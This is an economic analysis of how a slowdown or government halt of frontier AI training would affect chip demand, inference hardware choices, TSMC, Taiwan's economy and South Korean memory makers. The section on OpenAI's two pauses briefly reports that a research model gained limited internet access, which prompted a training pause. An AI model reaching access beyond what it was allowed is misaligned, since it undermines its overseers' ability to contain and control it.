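Other share movements give this reading some support. Technology shares in the S&P 500 fell by 1.67 per cent, while communication services shares rose by 2.79 per cent. The latter group includes Alphabet and Meta, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, which would save money at their suppliers' expense if the race slowed. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, likewise suggested that a coordinated slowdown could relieve financial pressure on AI developers. But Alphabet and Meta also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors may simply have expected these rivals to weaken.

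Others thought the sell-off meant little. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026), published the day before trading resumed, reported that market watchers expected a brief fall with limited long-term effect. 박's *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라* (2026) reported that Bank of America called the controversy "noise" compared with the long-term trend in AI investment. The bank described a prisoner's dilemma in which AI companies might all prefer to slow down but none could risk doing so first. Deutsche Bank also found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals kept investing.

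The two banks may well have been right about September, but their argument doesn't apply to a halt that governments impose on every company, because no company would then have to slow down alone. The research firm Bernstein made the more relevant argument that a slowdown is not a pause, and that inference now drives more of the demand for AI chips, which were still in short supply. The point about inference could hold even if training stopped, provided that inference kept growing without better models. That condition was not tested in September, because developers kept releasing new models.

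People in the chip industry were similarly confident. A memory industry official told 박 that customers were still asking for more and had given no sign of cutting orders. Customers were also signing long-term supply agreements for memory they would need years later. Liu (2026) reported in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that industry sources generally expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising. They were well placed to know about current orders, but suppliers have an interest in reassuring shareholders, and a few days is too short for a cloud company to revise its building plans.

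### What happened to prices and orders afterwards

Chip shares recovered at least part of their losses within weeks. The Philadelphia index stood at about 12,433 during trading on 23 September, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026), and closed about 6 per cent higher, at 13,218, on 6 October. A rise of that size would reverse a fall of 5.86 per cent, but the index may not have regained its level from before the essay, since it may have fallen further between 14 and 23 September.

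Orders show no sign of a fall. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) cites figures from the American industry association that put worldwide chip sales at $172.58 billion in September, up 7.9 per cent from August. Third-quarter sales were 24.1 per cent higher than in the second quarter. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and chipmakers were mostly filling orders placed months earlier. Rising memory prices could also hide a fall in the number of chips sold.

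ASML's October results are better evidence, because its customers have to plan years ahead. McKeever (2026) reported in *Chip Stock Selloff Deepens in Asia, Extends to Europe and US* that the company raised the lower end of its 2026 sales forecast from €43 billion to €44 billion, and that some customers were interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. Chipmakers evidently did not see the calls for a slowdown as a reason to stop expanding.

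### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI went further than Amodei had asked and stopped some training twice. In August it put a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

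The two pauses were too short to have a visible effect on chip sales. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's research used about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing. Even if all the chips used for that research had stood idle for the roughly 25 days of the two pauses, the world would have lost less than 0.4 per cent of a year's AI computing. If OpenAI's share had doubled by the autumn of 2026, the loss would still have been under 1 per cent. The actual loss was certainly smaller, because experiments and other research could continue.

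More importantly, OpenAI expected to resume training. A developer that plans to train again in two weeks keeps its rented chips and contracts, and can catch up on the delayed work later. Its cloud suppliers then have no reason to cancel orders with Nvidia, and Nvidia has no reason to cancel orders with TSMC. A halt of unknown length would give all of them a reason to cancel. The pauses show that a large developer can stop major training runs at short notice without disturbing the supply chain, as long as everyone expects the stop to be brief.

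### The larger fall in October

Chip shares soon fell much further for other reasons. According to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026), the Philadelphia index closed lower for eight straight trading days to 16 October, losing 15.7 per cent. High American inflation had raised expectations of another interest rate rise, and investors were worried about how much AI companies were borrowing. Reports that the Chinese company CXMT had made progress on a new memory design added to the losses of its South Korean competitors.

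On 15 October SK Hynix fell 11 per cent, Samsung 9.5 per cent and ASML 6.5 per cent. Nvidia was down 2.6 per cent in early trading and TSMC lost 2 per cent. Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven onder druk door zorgen over AI-investeringen* (2026) again listed ASML, ASM International and BE Semiconductor as the big losers in Amsterdam. TSMC and Nvidia held up better than the memory and equipment makers in both September and October, although the October falls stemmed from concerns about inflation and competition from CXMT rather than a proposal to slow AI down. The relative sizes of the September falls may therefore reflect how sharply each company's shares react to any bad news about AI spending.

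Business was also excellent when shares fell in October. TSMC had just reported quarterly revenue 41 per cent higher than a year earlier, and CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) noted that chipmakers were posting record profits. Lower share prices would reduce exports only if they made it harder for cloud companies to raise money for data centres, and a halt would carry the same risk.

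## Chips designed for running models

If a halt left inference as the only large use of AI chips, buyers would order whatever hardware suited it best. Some new inference chips use no high-bandwidth memory or are not made by TSMC. Buyers' choice of chip would therefore affect each exporter's share of the remaining orders.

### How training and inference load a chip

Chips that train a model together must combine their results at every step. Google therefore joins 9,600 of its TPU 8t training chips into one machine and can connect about 134,000 of them on a single network, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

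Inference has two stages. First, the model reads the prompt, which may include a long document or code base. It processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory in thousands of calculations. This stage resembles training, and the chip's arithmetic speed usually limits it. Then the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the parameters again for every token. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that memory speed limits this second stage and leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Qwen3, a Chinese model, moves roughly 100 times as much data per calculation when writing as when reading.

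Large models need several chips for inference too, but the chips exchange small messages while a user waits, so keeping delays short matters more than how much data a link can carry. In the network for Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, a message takes at most 7 hops between chips, compared with 16 in Google's previous layout.

### How memory speed limits an answer

Google's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters, which fill 31 gigabytes (GB) if each takes one byte. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which it can read at 19.2 terabytes (19,200 GB) a second (Nvidia 2026). The GPU has to read all 31 GB to generate each token, so one user can get at most about 619 tokens (19,200 ÷ 31), or some 460 English words, a second. The calculations for those tokens would use well under 1 per cent of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. Faster arithmetic would therefore not raise the limit,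 which is proportional to memory speed.

The GPU can use its spare arithmetic by serving many people at once, because one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. It must also read a key-value cache for each conversation, which stores calculations about the text so far. If each cache takes 5 GB, 50 caches and the parameters come to 281 GB, which nearly fills the memory. The GPU can read that much only 68 times a second, so 50 users get about 3,400 tokens a second in total, compared with almost 31,000 if it had to read only the parameters. Longer conversations need larger caches, which take up more memory and take longer to read.

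The division into two stages is a simplification. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate reading and writing chips, shows that memory can limit reading when prompts are very long, and that arithmetic can limit writing when a chip serves many users at once. Even with many users, memory speed still limits the part of the work that uses each user's cache, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

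### Four designs

The Rubin GPU handles training and both stages of inference, while Google designed the TPU 8i for inference alone. Both chips depend on high-bandwidth memory. Two other Nvidia designs instead use SRAM, very fast memory built into the processor itself, or GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. The table uses the 2025 design of the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia later withdrew.

| Chip | Main memory | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Maker and process | Packaging |
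|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB HBM4 | 19.2 | TSMC, 3 nm | CoWoS |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB HBM3e | 8.6 | TSMC, apparently 2 nm | CoWoS or similar |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX (2025 design) | 128 GB GDDR7 | 2 | TSMC, 3 nm | Standard circuit board |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | Samsung, 4 nm | No HBM to attach, so no need for CoWoS |

Google's TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as the training version, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026). Google chose that amount to suit the key-value caches of models that reason at length before answering.

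Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a chip for reading long prompts. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* argues that expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is wasted on this task because reading uses little of the memory's speed. The CPX was to have 60 per cent of the Rubin GPU's arithmetic speed but only about a tenth of its memory speed. Nvidia had dropped the chip from its plans by March 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*.

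Reports conflict on the future of Nvidia's Rubin CPX. 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* reported around the start of September that Nvidia had revived the project, citing the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. Kuo expected production in early 2027, with 168 GB of HBM4 in place of the GDDR7. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had confirmed the cancellation. In either case, Nvidia will not produce the version with cheap GDDR7 memory.

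Nvidia obtained the Groq design in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the chip was in production by August, and that a rack of them generated 3,431 tokens a second for a single user of Gemma 4 31B. That is more than five times the limit for one Rubin GPU, but each Groq chip has so little memory that even this fairly small model needs about 62 of them at one byte per parameter. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,000 Groq chips, or four Rubin GPUs. Nvidia pairs the chip with GPUs rather than offering it as a replacement. The Rubin GPUs process the prompt and manage the key-value cache, and the Groq chips speed up the rest of token generation.

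Intel has taken a cheaper approach. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) describes an air-cooled inference card with 160 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones and laptops, and up to 480 GB on other companies' versions. *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* (Tom's Hardware) gives its memory speed as 1.5 terabytes a second. By the same calculation as before, the card could generate at most 48 tokens a second for one user of the Gemma model. This is faster than anyone reads, so the card could suit a company with a few dozen employees. A large cloud service would need many more of these cards than GPUs.

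### Which suppliers gain or lose

Google's two chips offer the clearest comparison because the company designed them at the same time, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models. Providing 1,000 petaflops of computing (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) takes about 79 TPU 8t chips with about 475 stacks of HBM, or 99 TPU 8i chips with 792 stacks. A complete switch from the 8t to the 8i would therefore raise HBM orders by two-thirds and chip orders by a quarter for the same amount of computing. The TPU 8i is also the larger chip, so TSMC would sell more wafers and more packaging.

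Most buyers would see a smaller change. Nvidia sells the same Rubin GPU for training and inference, so a customer who used it only for inference would still need the same memory, wafers and packaging per unit of computing.

The other designs would move orders between suppliers. A buyer that paired each Rubin GPU with one Rubin CPX of the 2025 design would have needed about 38 per cent less HBM than one that got the same computing power from Rubin GPUs alone. TSMC would have kept the wafer orders but lost some CoWoS work. SK Hynix and Samsung would have made up part of their lost HBM sales by selling GDDR7, which both also make. The Groq chip moves processor manufacturing from Taiwan to South Korea. ServeTheHome points out that Nvidia can have these chips made without using its scarce allocation of TSMC wafers.

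| Supplier | Buyers choose inference chips with HBM (TPU 8i) | Cheaper chips read the prompts (2025 CPX) | On-chip memory does part of the writing (Groq 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, chip fabrication | Gains | Little change | Loses if Groq chips replace GPUs |
| TSMC, CoWoS | Gains | Loses | Loses if Groq chips replace GPUs |
| SK Hynix and Samsung, HBM | Gain most | Lose, but sell more GDDR7 | Lose if Groq chips replace GPUs |
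| Samsung, foundry | No change | No change | Gains |
| ASML and Japanese suppliers | Gain slightly | Lose some sales of HBM and packaging tools | Gain if the extra silicon outweighs lost HBM |

ASML and the Japanese suppliers have less at stake in the choice, because they sell to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix alike. On-chip memory could help them, because it takes up far more silicon per gigabyte than stacked memory. A model that runs on Groq chips therefore needs many more wafers, and Samsung would need machines to process them.

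A halt would free training chips, which would push new orders further towards memory. A TPU 8t does about 25 per cent more arithmetic than a TPU 8i but reads its memory only 76 per cent as fast, so it is better than the 8i at processing prompts but worse at writing answers. Owners could use the freed chips to process prompts and buy new chips mainly for writing answers. The freed chips would have plenty of work if Kuo is right that processing prompts and building their caches make up more than half of all inference work.

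None of this would make up for a large fall in demand. If inference doubled in the year after a broad halt, purchases of computing would fall 69 per cent below plan. Even if every buyer had planned to buy the TPU 8t and bought the TPU 8i instead, HBM orders would still fall by 48 per cent and the number of chips by 61 per cent. Many buyers already order chips for inference, so the switch would offset less of the fall than this.

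### Whether inference needs cheaper memory or more of it

Some people in the industry expect inference to need less of the costly memory and packaging that training chips use, while others expect it to need more because of long prompts and AI agents.

The withdrawal of the CPX counts against the first prediction. Prompt reading should be the easiest job to do without HBM, yet Digital Today (2026) reported before the withdrawal that industry sources thought GDDR7 too slow and too small for this job in real use. This fits the finding in *SPAD* about very long prompts. But the withdrawal doesn't prove the idea was technically unsound, because GDDR7 was in short supply, and Nvidia had just bought Groq's technology and had a new product to promote.

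Even the version that Kuo described would have 42 per cent less HBM than a Rubin GPU, with nearly the same arithmetic speed. Kuo said that Nvidia recommended buying one for each Rubin GPU. A customer who did so would get about a fifth less HBM per processor than one who bought only Rubin GPUs. Specialised inference hardware can therefore reduce the need for HBM without eliminating it.

The case for more memory is stronger, but much of the added memory need not be HBM. Ma and Patterson list several trends that strain memory, including longer prompts, models that write out long chains of reasoning, and models that hold hundreds of specialised parts but use only a few for each token. Agents also need more memory because they keep long histories while they wait for other programs to respond. Storing these idle histories in HBM is expensive. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose by about 35 per cent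 between 2023 and 2025, according to Ma and Patterson, while ordinary memory became cheaper until the shortage of 2026.

Nvidia has responded by moving idle caches elsewhere. Each of its new Vera processors, which work alongside the GPUs, can hold up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, and a further layer of shared storage keeps caches for later use. The Rubin GPU has no more HBM than its predecessor, but the memory is about twice as fast. In a test that replays the work of coding agents, a Rubin rack still produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of the older GPUs. So agents can do far more work without more HBM on each chip, though Nvidia may also have decided against adding more because of the shortage.

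Flash memory, which is cheaper still, could later store more of the data. Ma and Patterson describe a stacked version that would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for a typical stack of HBM4. Flash wears out if a chip rewrites it often, so it suits parameters and reference documents but not a cache that changes with every token. SanDisk, an American company, proposed the stacked version, and SK Hynix has joined its development.

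With a complete shift to inference, the amount of HBM per unit of computing would most likely stay level or rise somewhat, while demand for ordinary memory would rise more clearly. Fast memory matters most when a model is generating its answer, and the only product here that handles this stage at high speed without HBM still relies on GPUs that have it. South Korea's memory makers are fairly well placed in either case, since they sell nearly every kind of memory in these designs. TSMC's packaging business is more exposed if cheaper chips succeed.

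### How quickly factories could change their mix

Chip production can shift fastest between two finished designs that use the same process. If Google wanted fewer TPU 8t chips and more TPU 8i chips, TSMC could start printing the 8i pattern on new wafers with largely the same machines. The new mix would probably take one or two quarters to reach customers, because a wafer spends months in the factory.

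Changing a design takes longer. The Groq chip was in production eight months after Nvidia's deal, but Groq had already done much of the work. Digital Today noted that replacing GDDR7 with HBM in the CPX meant redesigning the chip, and Kuo expected production about a year after other plans had overtaken the original announcement. Moving a design from TSMC to Samsung would also take a year or more, because each foundry's process has its own design rules.

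Memory makers could probably move some production from HBM to ordinary memory within a few quarters, since both start as similar wafers. Going the other way is harder because HBM needs stacking equipment and customers must approve each version. 3DTested's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* reported that a change in Nvidia's requirements had set HBM4 back by at least a quarter, though Nvidia denied any delay. HBM stacking machines and CoWoS packaging lines have few other large uses, so they could stand idle if buyers turned to chips without HBM, even while the wafer factories stayed busy.

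## TSMC and Taiwan's economy

TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Chips for what the company calls high-performance computing brought in 68 per cent of it and smartphone chips 21 per cent, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October earnings call. Processes of 7 nanometres and below accounted for 79 per cent of wafer revenue. A halt would put less of TSMC's sales at risk than these percentages suggest, because many of these chips are not used for AI.

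### How much of TSMC's revenue comes from AI

High-performance computing is a broad category. 3DTested says it ranges from cheap PC processors and game console chips to the largest AI chips, and it also covers network switches and ordinary servers. The share of advanced processes is no better a guide to AI demand, since phone processors use them too.

TSMC last published AI's share of its revenue in January. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that AI accelerators, the company's term for AI chips, had brought in a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue. A share of 18 per cent would be about $22 billion, or slightly under a third of high-performance computing revenue. Wei expected AI accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing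 Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, an analyst asked for an update, and Wei said only that growth was now stronger than that.

The AI share for the third quarter therefore has to be estimated. If AI chips still made up the same part of high-performance computing as in 2025, revenue from them was about $10 billion. If they accounted for all the growth in that category since 2025, it was almost $20 billion. The lower figure is probably closer for AI chips alone, because they need advanced packaging, and in January TSMC expected packaging to rise only from slightly over 10 per cent of revenue in 2025 to the low teens in 2026.

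But AI data centres also buy server processors and network chips that TSMC makes, and a halt would reduce those orders too. A reasonable middle estimate of TSMC's total sales of chips for AI data centres is $15 billion a quarter, about a third of its revenue.

### The loss in dollars

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, so a fall in global purchases of these chips would cut its AI sales by roughly the same percentage. The table applies the first-year shortfalls from the purchases formula to sales of $15 billion a quarter. The ranges in brackets use $10 billion and $20 billion a quarter.

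| Growth in remaining AI use during the first year | Quarterly loss, narrow halt | Quarterly loss, broad halt |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold, as planned | $0.7 billion (0.5–0.9) | $4.3 billion (2.9–5.7) |
| 2.5-fold | $4.3 billion (2.9–5.8) | $7.3 billion (4.9–9.8) |
| Twofold | $8.0 billion (5.3–10.6) | $10.4 billion (6.9–13.8) |
| None | $15 billion (10–20) | $15 billion (10–20) |

A narrow halt that left inference growing as planned would cost TSMC less than 2 per cent of its revenue. If AI use only doubled, the loss would be 17 per cent under a narrow halt and 22 per cent under a broad one.

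These losses are measured against planned sales. TSMC expects total revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter. If its AI sales had been due to rise by 60 per cent over the next year, from $15 billion a quarter to $24 billion, a broad halt with AI use doubling would leave them at about $7.4 billion. With other sales unchanged, total revenue would be about $39 billion a quarter, slightly less than in the second quarter of 2026. Even if AI sales started from $20 billion, total revenue would fall only to about its first-quarter level. The halt would therefore set TSMC's revenue back by two or three quarters, although the loss relative to the growth plan would be much larger.

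Profit would fall faster than revenue because a chip factory costs nearly as much to own when idle. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 per cent in the third quarter. If revenue fell to $39 billion and costs stayed the same, the margin would be about 51 per cent, about the same as in 2025. The actual margin would be somewhat lower because depreciation on new factories would keep rising.

If AI use was doubling each year, the chips freed from research could cover the growth for three or four months. Orders for new chips might almost stop during that time and then partly recover.

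### What could use the freed capacity

The existing shortage would soften the fall in demand. In July, a Deutsche Bank analyst told Wei he assumed demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30 to 50 per cent above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was higher. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". According to Yicai, he said in October that the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

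Those processes bring in roughly $17 billion a quarter, so under the analyst's assumption, unfilled orders would be worth $5 billion to $8 billion. That would cover the whole loss from a broad halt if inference grew as planned, and between half and four-fifths of it if AI use only doubled. But much of this backlog is for AI data centres, and those orders would also shrink in a halt.

Customers also tend to ask for more than they need when chips are scarce. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore estimates demand itself and checks the progress of data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

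TSMC could use some of the freed capacity to make phone and PC processors. It already shifts production between its 7, 5 and 3 nanometre processes and is converting 5 nanometre machines to make 3 nanometre chips. Apple would be an obvious buyer. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* that Apple and Nvidia dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September.

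TSMC would struggle to replace lost AI revenue with chips for phones and computers, because too few people want new ones. It earned just under $10 billion from smartphone chips in the third quarter, and that would have to almost double to replace the $8 billion to $10 billion it would lose if AI use only doubled. Consumer demand is weak because memory and other components have become expensive. A halt would probably make memory cheaper, and sales of phones and PCs might then recover, but TSMC would gain less from this than other chipmakers. Wei said in January that TSMC mostly supplies expensive phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to memory prices, so it has fewer lost orders to win back.

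### Packaging lines and new factories

TSMC would find its CoWoS lines much harder to fill. It doesn't report CoWoS revenue separately, but if advanced packaging as a whole made up 13 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, it brought in about $6 billion.

Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity vary. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reported that the Japanese bank Mizuho had raised its forecast for 2026 from 120,000 wafers a month to 140,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates 130,000 by the end of the year and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites market talk in July of 200,000 or more in 2027.

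Suppose TSMC has capacity for 130,000 wafers a month when a halt begins and had expected to need 200,000 a month one year later. If a broad halt left demand 28.5 per cent below that forecast, TSMC would need capacity for 143,000, so the existing lines would stay full but most of the expansion would be wasted. If AI use only doubled and demand was 69 per cent below the forecast, TSMC would need capacity for 62,000, and more than half of the existing lines would be idle.

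TSMC has some protection against this because, after a halt, customers might bring back some of the packaging work that now goes elsewhere. TSMC is short of packaging capacity, so some work has gone to the American company Amkor and the Taiwanese company UMC, and Intel is offering its own alternative. Wei said in July that he welcomed the extra capacity because the shortage was limiting his customers' growth.

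Server processors could also use the packaging lines. Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that support AI agents to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. But those orders would be weakest if agents failed to spread, which is also when TSMC would need them most.

Packaging is a small part of TSMC's investment. The company now plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Between 70 and 80 per cent of that is for advanced processes, which can also make phone and PC chips. Another 10 to 20 per cent, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, is split among packaging, testing and making masks, the stencils for printing circuits.

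TSMC intends to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, in addition to its plants abroad. Two of the new plants, both in Tainan, will make 3 nanometre chips. One is due to start production in the first half of 2027 and the other in the first half of 2028. On average, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect TSMC's capital spending to rise to $75 billion in 2027.

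Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing so much without care would be "a big disaster". TSMC checks data centres and customers' finances, but these checks cannot show what governments will forbid, so a halt is hard to guard against.

TSMC could nevertheless afford a mistake. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and in the third quarter its operations generated twice as much cash as it invested. It could also protect its finances by delaying factories it had not yet equipped, though this would pass the loss to builders and machine makers. Machines already on order would be harder to deal with. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, so deliveries could continue well into a halt.

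### Exports and what stays in Taiwan

Taiwan's exports reached a record $96.76 billion in October 2026, 58.9 per cent more than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026) reports that two technology categories made up 83 per cent of the total, but those categories include much more than AI hardware. Some of the growth also came from higher prices. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026) reports that the finance ministry named higher prices among the causes of that earlier record.

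Exports equal about 60 per cent of Taiwan's GDP, according to Darson Chiu, the head of a confederation of Asia-Pacific chambers of commerce, who is cited in Chen and LaMattina's *Could an AI Market Correction Threaten Taiwan's Growth?* The ratio is probably higher now, since exports have been growing several times as fast as the economy. This does not mean that more than half of Taiwan's income depends on foreign orders, because GDP counts only the value that companies add within the country, while the value of an exported AI server includes expensive foreign parts, such as Korean memory.

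Between October 2025 and October 2026, Taiwan's monthly exports rose by about $36 billion and its imports by about $30 billion, or 82 cents of extra imports for each extra dollar of exports. The May figures in *AI drives exports to near record high* (Hsu, 2026) give 80 cents. These ratios overstate the foreign content of servers, because imports also include costly oil and the machines that TSMC installs in its factories. Still, a fall in exports would bring a large fall in imports, so GDP would lose much less than the trade figures implied.

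TSMC's revenue in the third quarter equalled only about 18 per cent of Taiwan's exports, but most of the price of its chips stays in Taiwan as profit, wages and the cost of factories. A dollar of sales lost by TSMC would therefore reduce GDP by far more than a dollar lost by a server assembler.

Taiwan's GDP is about $1 trillion a year. Under a broad halt with AI use doubling, TSMC would lose $10.4 billion a quarter, or $41 billion a year. If four-fifths of that was value added in Taiwan, GDP would be roughly 3.3 per cent below plan.

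Suppose that servers make up half of the technology exports, or about $40 billion a month, and that Taiwanese companies other than TSMC add a tenth of the servers' value. The same 69 per cent fall would then cut exports by about $28 billion a month but GDP by only $2.8 billion a month, which over a year is another 3.3 per cent of GDP. The total loss would be between 6 and 7 per cent of GDP, or just under 3 per cent if inference grew as planned. The assumptions about servers are guesses, and the calculation leaves out lost construction work and household spending.

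Chiu gives no figure for the damage, but he regards a cut in capital spending by the large AI companies as the main warning sign for Taiwan. The International Monetary Fund named a correction in the AI market as one of the risks when it lowered its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3 per cent.

### Growth, taxes and wages

Taiwan's economy grew by nearly 13 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025 and almost 15 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Silicon riches, salary struggles*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. *Asia's AI chip boom could spark regional economic renaissance*, an investor's column in Free Malaysia Today, gives 11.8 per cent for the first quarter. At either rate, a loss of 6 or 7 per cent of GDP would undo about half a year's growth. Output might well shrink for several quarters, but it would start from a level far above that of 2024.

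The AI boom has added surprisingly little to the government's budget so far. Tax revenue rose by 0.7 per cent in 2025, because a weak property market offset a 5.4 per cent increase in personal income tax. Taiwan's statistics agency forecasts growth of 6 to 8 per cent in 2026. If the boom ended, the government would have less spending to cut because it does not yet rely on a large AI windfall, though revenue from taxes on company profits may still catch up.

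Few people would lose their jobs directly. The column puts TSMC's workforce at roughly 65,000, although its bonus figures imply closer to 80,000. The average bonus for 2025 was just over T$2.6 million (about $83,000). Most Taiwanese work outside the technology sector and earn less than $1,500 a month, according to Dachrahn Wu, an economist at Taiwan's National Central University. The average TSMC bonus is therefore more than four years of their pay. Wu says ordinary salaries have hardly grown during the boom, and in June the central bank warned of an economy in which the wealthy thrive and people on low incomes struggle.

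A halt would also affect workers outside technology, because chip workers and shareholders would spend less. Retail sales grew by 6 to 8 per cent a year between February and April, compared with an average of 2.1 per cent over the previous decade. Shares made up 20 per cent of the average Taiwanese person's wealth in 2024, and TSMC accounts for more than 40 per cent of the main share index. If TSMC's shares fell by 30 per cent and all others held steady, the index would drop by 12 per cent, and a household with 20 per cent of its wealth in shares that tracked the index would lose 2.4 per cent of its wealth. Other technology shares would surely fall too, so the loss would be larger.

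Taiwan's other industries are too weak to replace chip exports. In Taichung, once a centre for machine tools, American tariffs have put many small manufacturers out of business, and others have put workers on unpaid leave. Taiwan also imports most of its energy, and rising chip prices have so far more than offset higher oil and gas prices. If a halt came while energy was still expensive, chip prices would fall and Taiwan would have less export income to pay for costlier imports.

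## High-bandwidth memory and South Korea's economy

HBM and the ordinary memory in phones and PCs compete for the same factory space, so the AI boom has made both expensive and a halt could make them cheap. South Korea's exposure therefore depends more on memory prices than on how much HBM its companies sell. By contrast, a fall in AI orders would reduce TSMC's sales of AI chips but hardly change the price of a phone processor.

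### Why HBM makes other memory scarce

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a kind of DRAM, memory that holds each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. For ordinary DRAM, a factory prints the chips on a wafer, cuts them apart and packages them. For HBM, it also makes thousands of vertical holes in each chip and fills them with metal. It then grinds the chips thin and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base chip, which passes data to and from the processor.

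The holes and extra connections take up space that could hold memory cells, so an HBM chip is larger than an ordinary chip with the same capacity. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, only 89 per cent of the stacks will work. In 2024 Micron said that its HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needed about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory.

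At that ratio, a factory that makes one more gigabyte of HBM gives up three gigabytes of ordinary memory. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. A PC with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of these chips, which cost its maker $408 at the November price.

Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it is apparently more profitable than HBM. SK Hynix's finance chief said in October that higher HBM prices for 2027 would narrow the gap in profitability between the two, as 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*. Higher HBM prices would narrow the gap only if ordinary memory was more profitable. At $51 a chip, ordinary memory costs $25.50 a gigabyte, so HBM that takes three times the wafer area per gigabyte would have to sell for about $77 a gigabyte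 to bring in as much revenue per wafer.

### What SK Hynix and Samsung earn

| July to September 2026 | SK Hynix | Samsung's chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 104.6 trillion won ($79 billion) | 147.1 trillion won ($110 billion) |
| Operating profit | 83.3 trillion won ($63 billion) | 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion) |
| Operating margin | 80% | 72% |

Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's revenue was more than four times as high as a year earlier. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that Samsung's chip division earned nearly all of the group's operating profit of 107.4 trillion won. Memory made up 140.7 trillion won of the division's revenue. Samsung's phone, television and appliance businesses lost 0.8 trillion won, according to 박's *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만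 140.7조* (2026). High memory prices probably contributed to that loss, so lower prices would give Samsung a small benefit that SK Hynix would not share.

These figures don't separate HBM from other memory. Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM sales in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. SK Hynix sells HBM mainly to Nvidia, while Samsung has a broader range of customers, including many in China.

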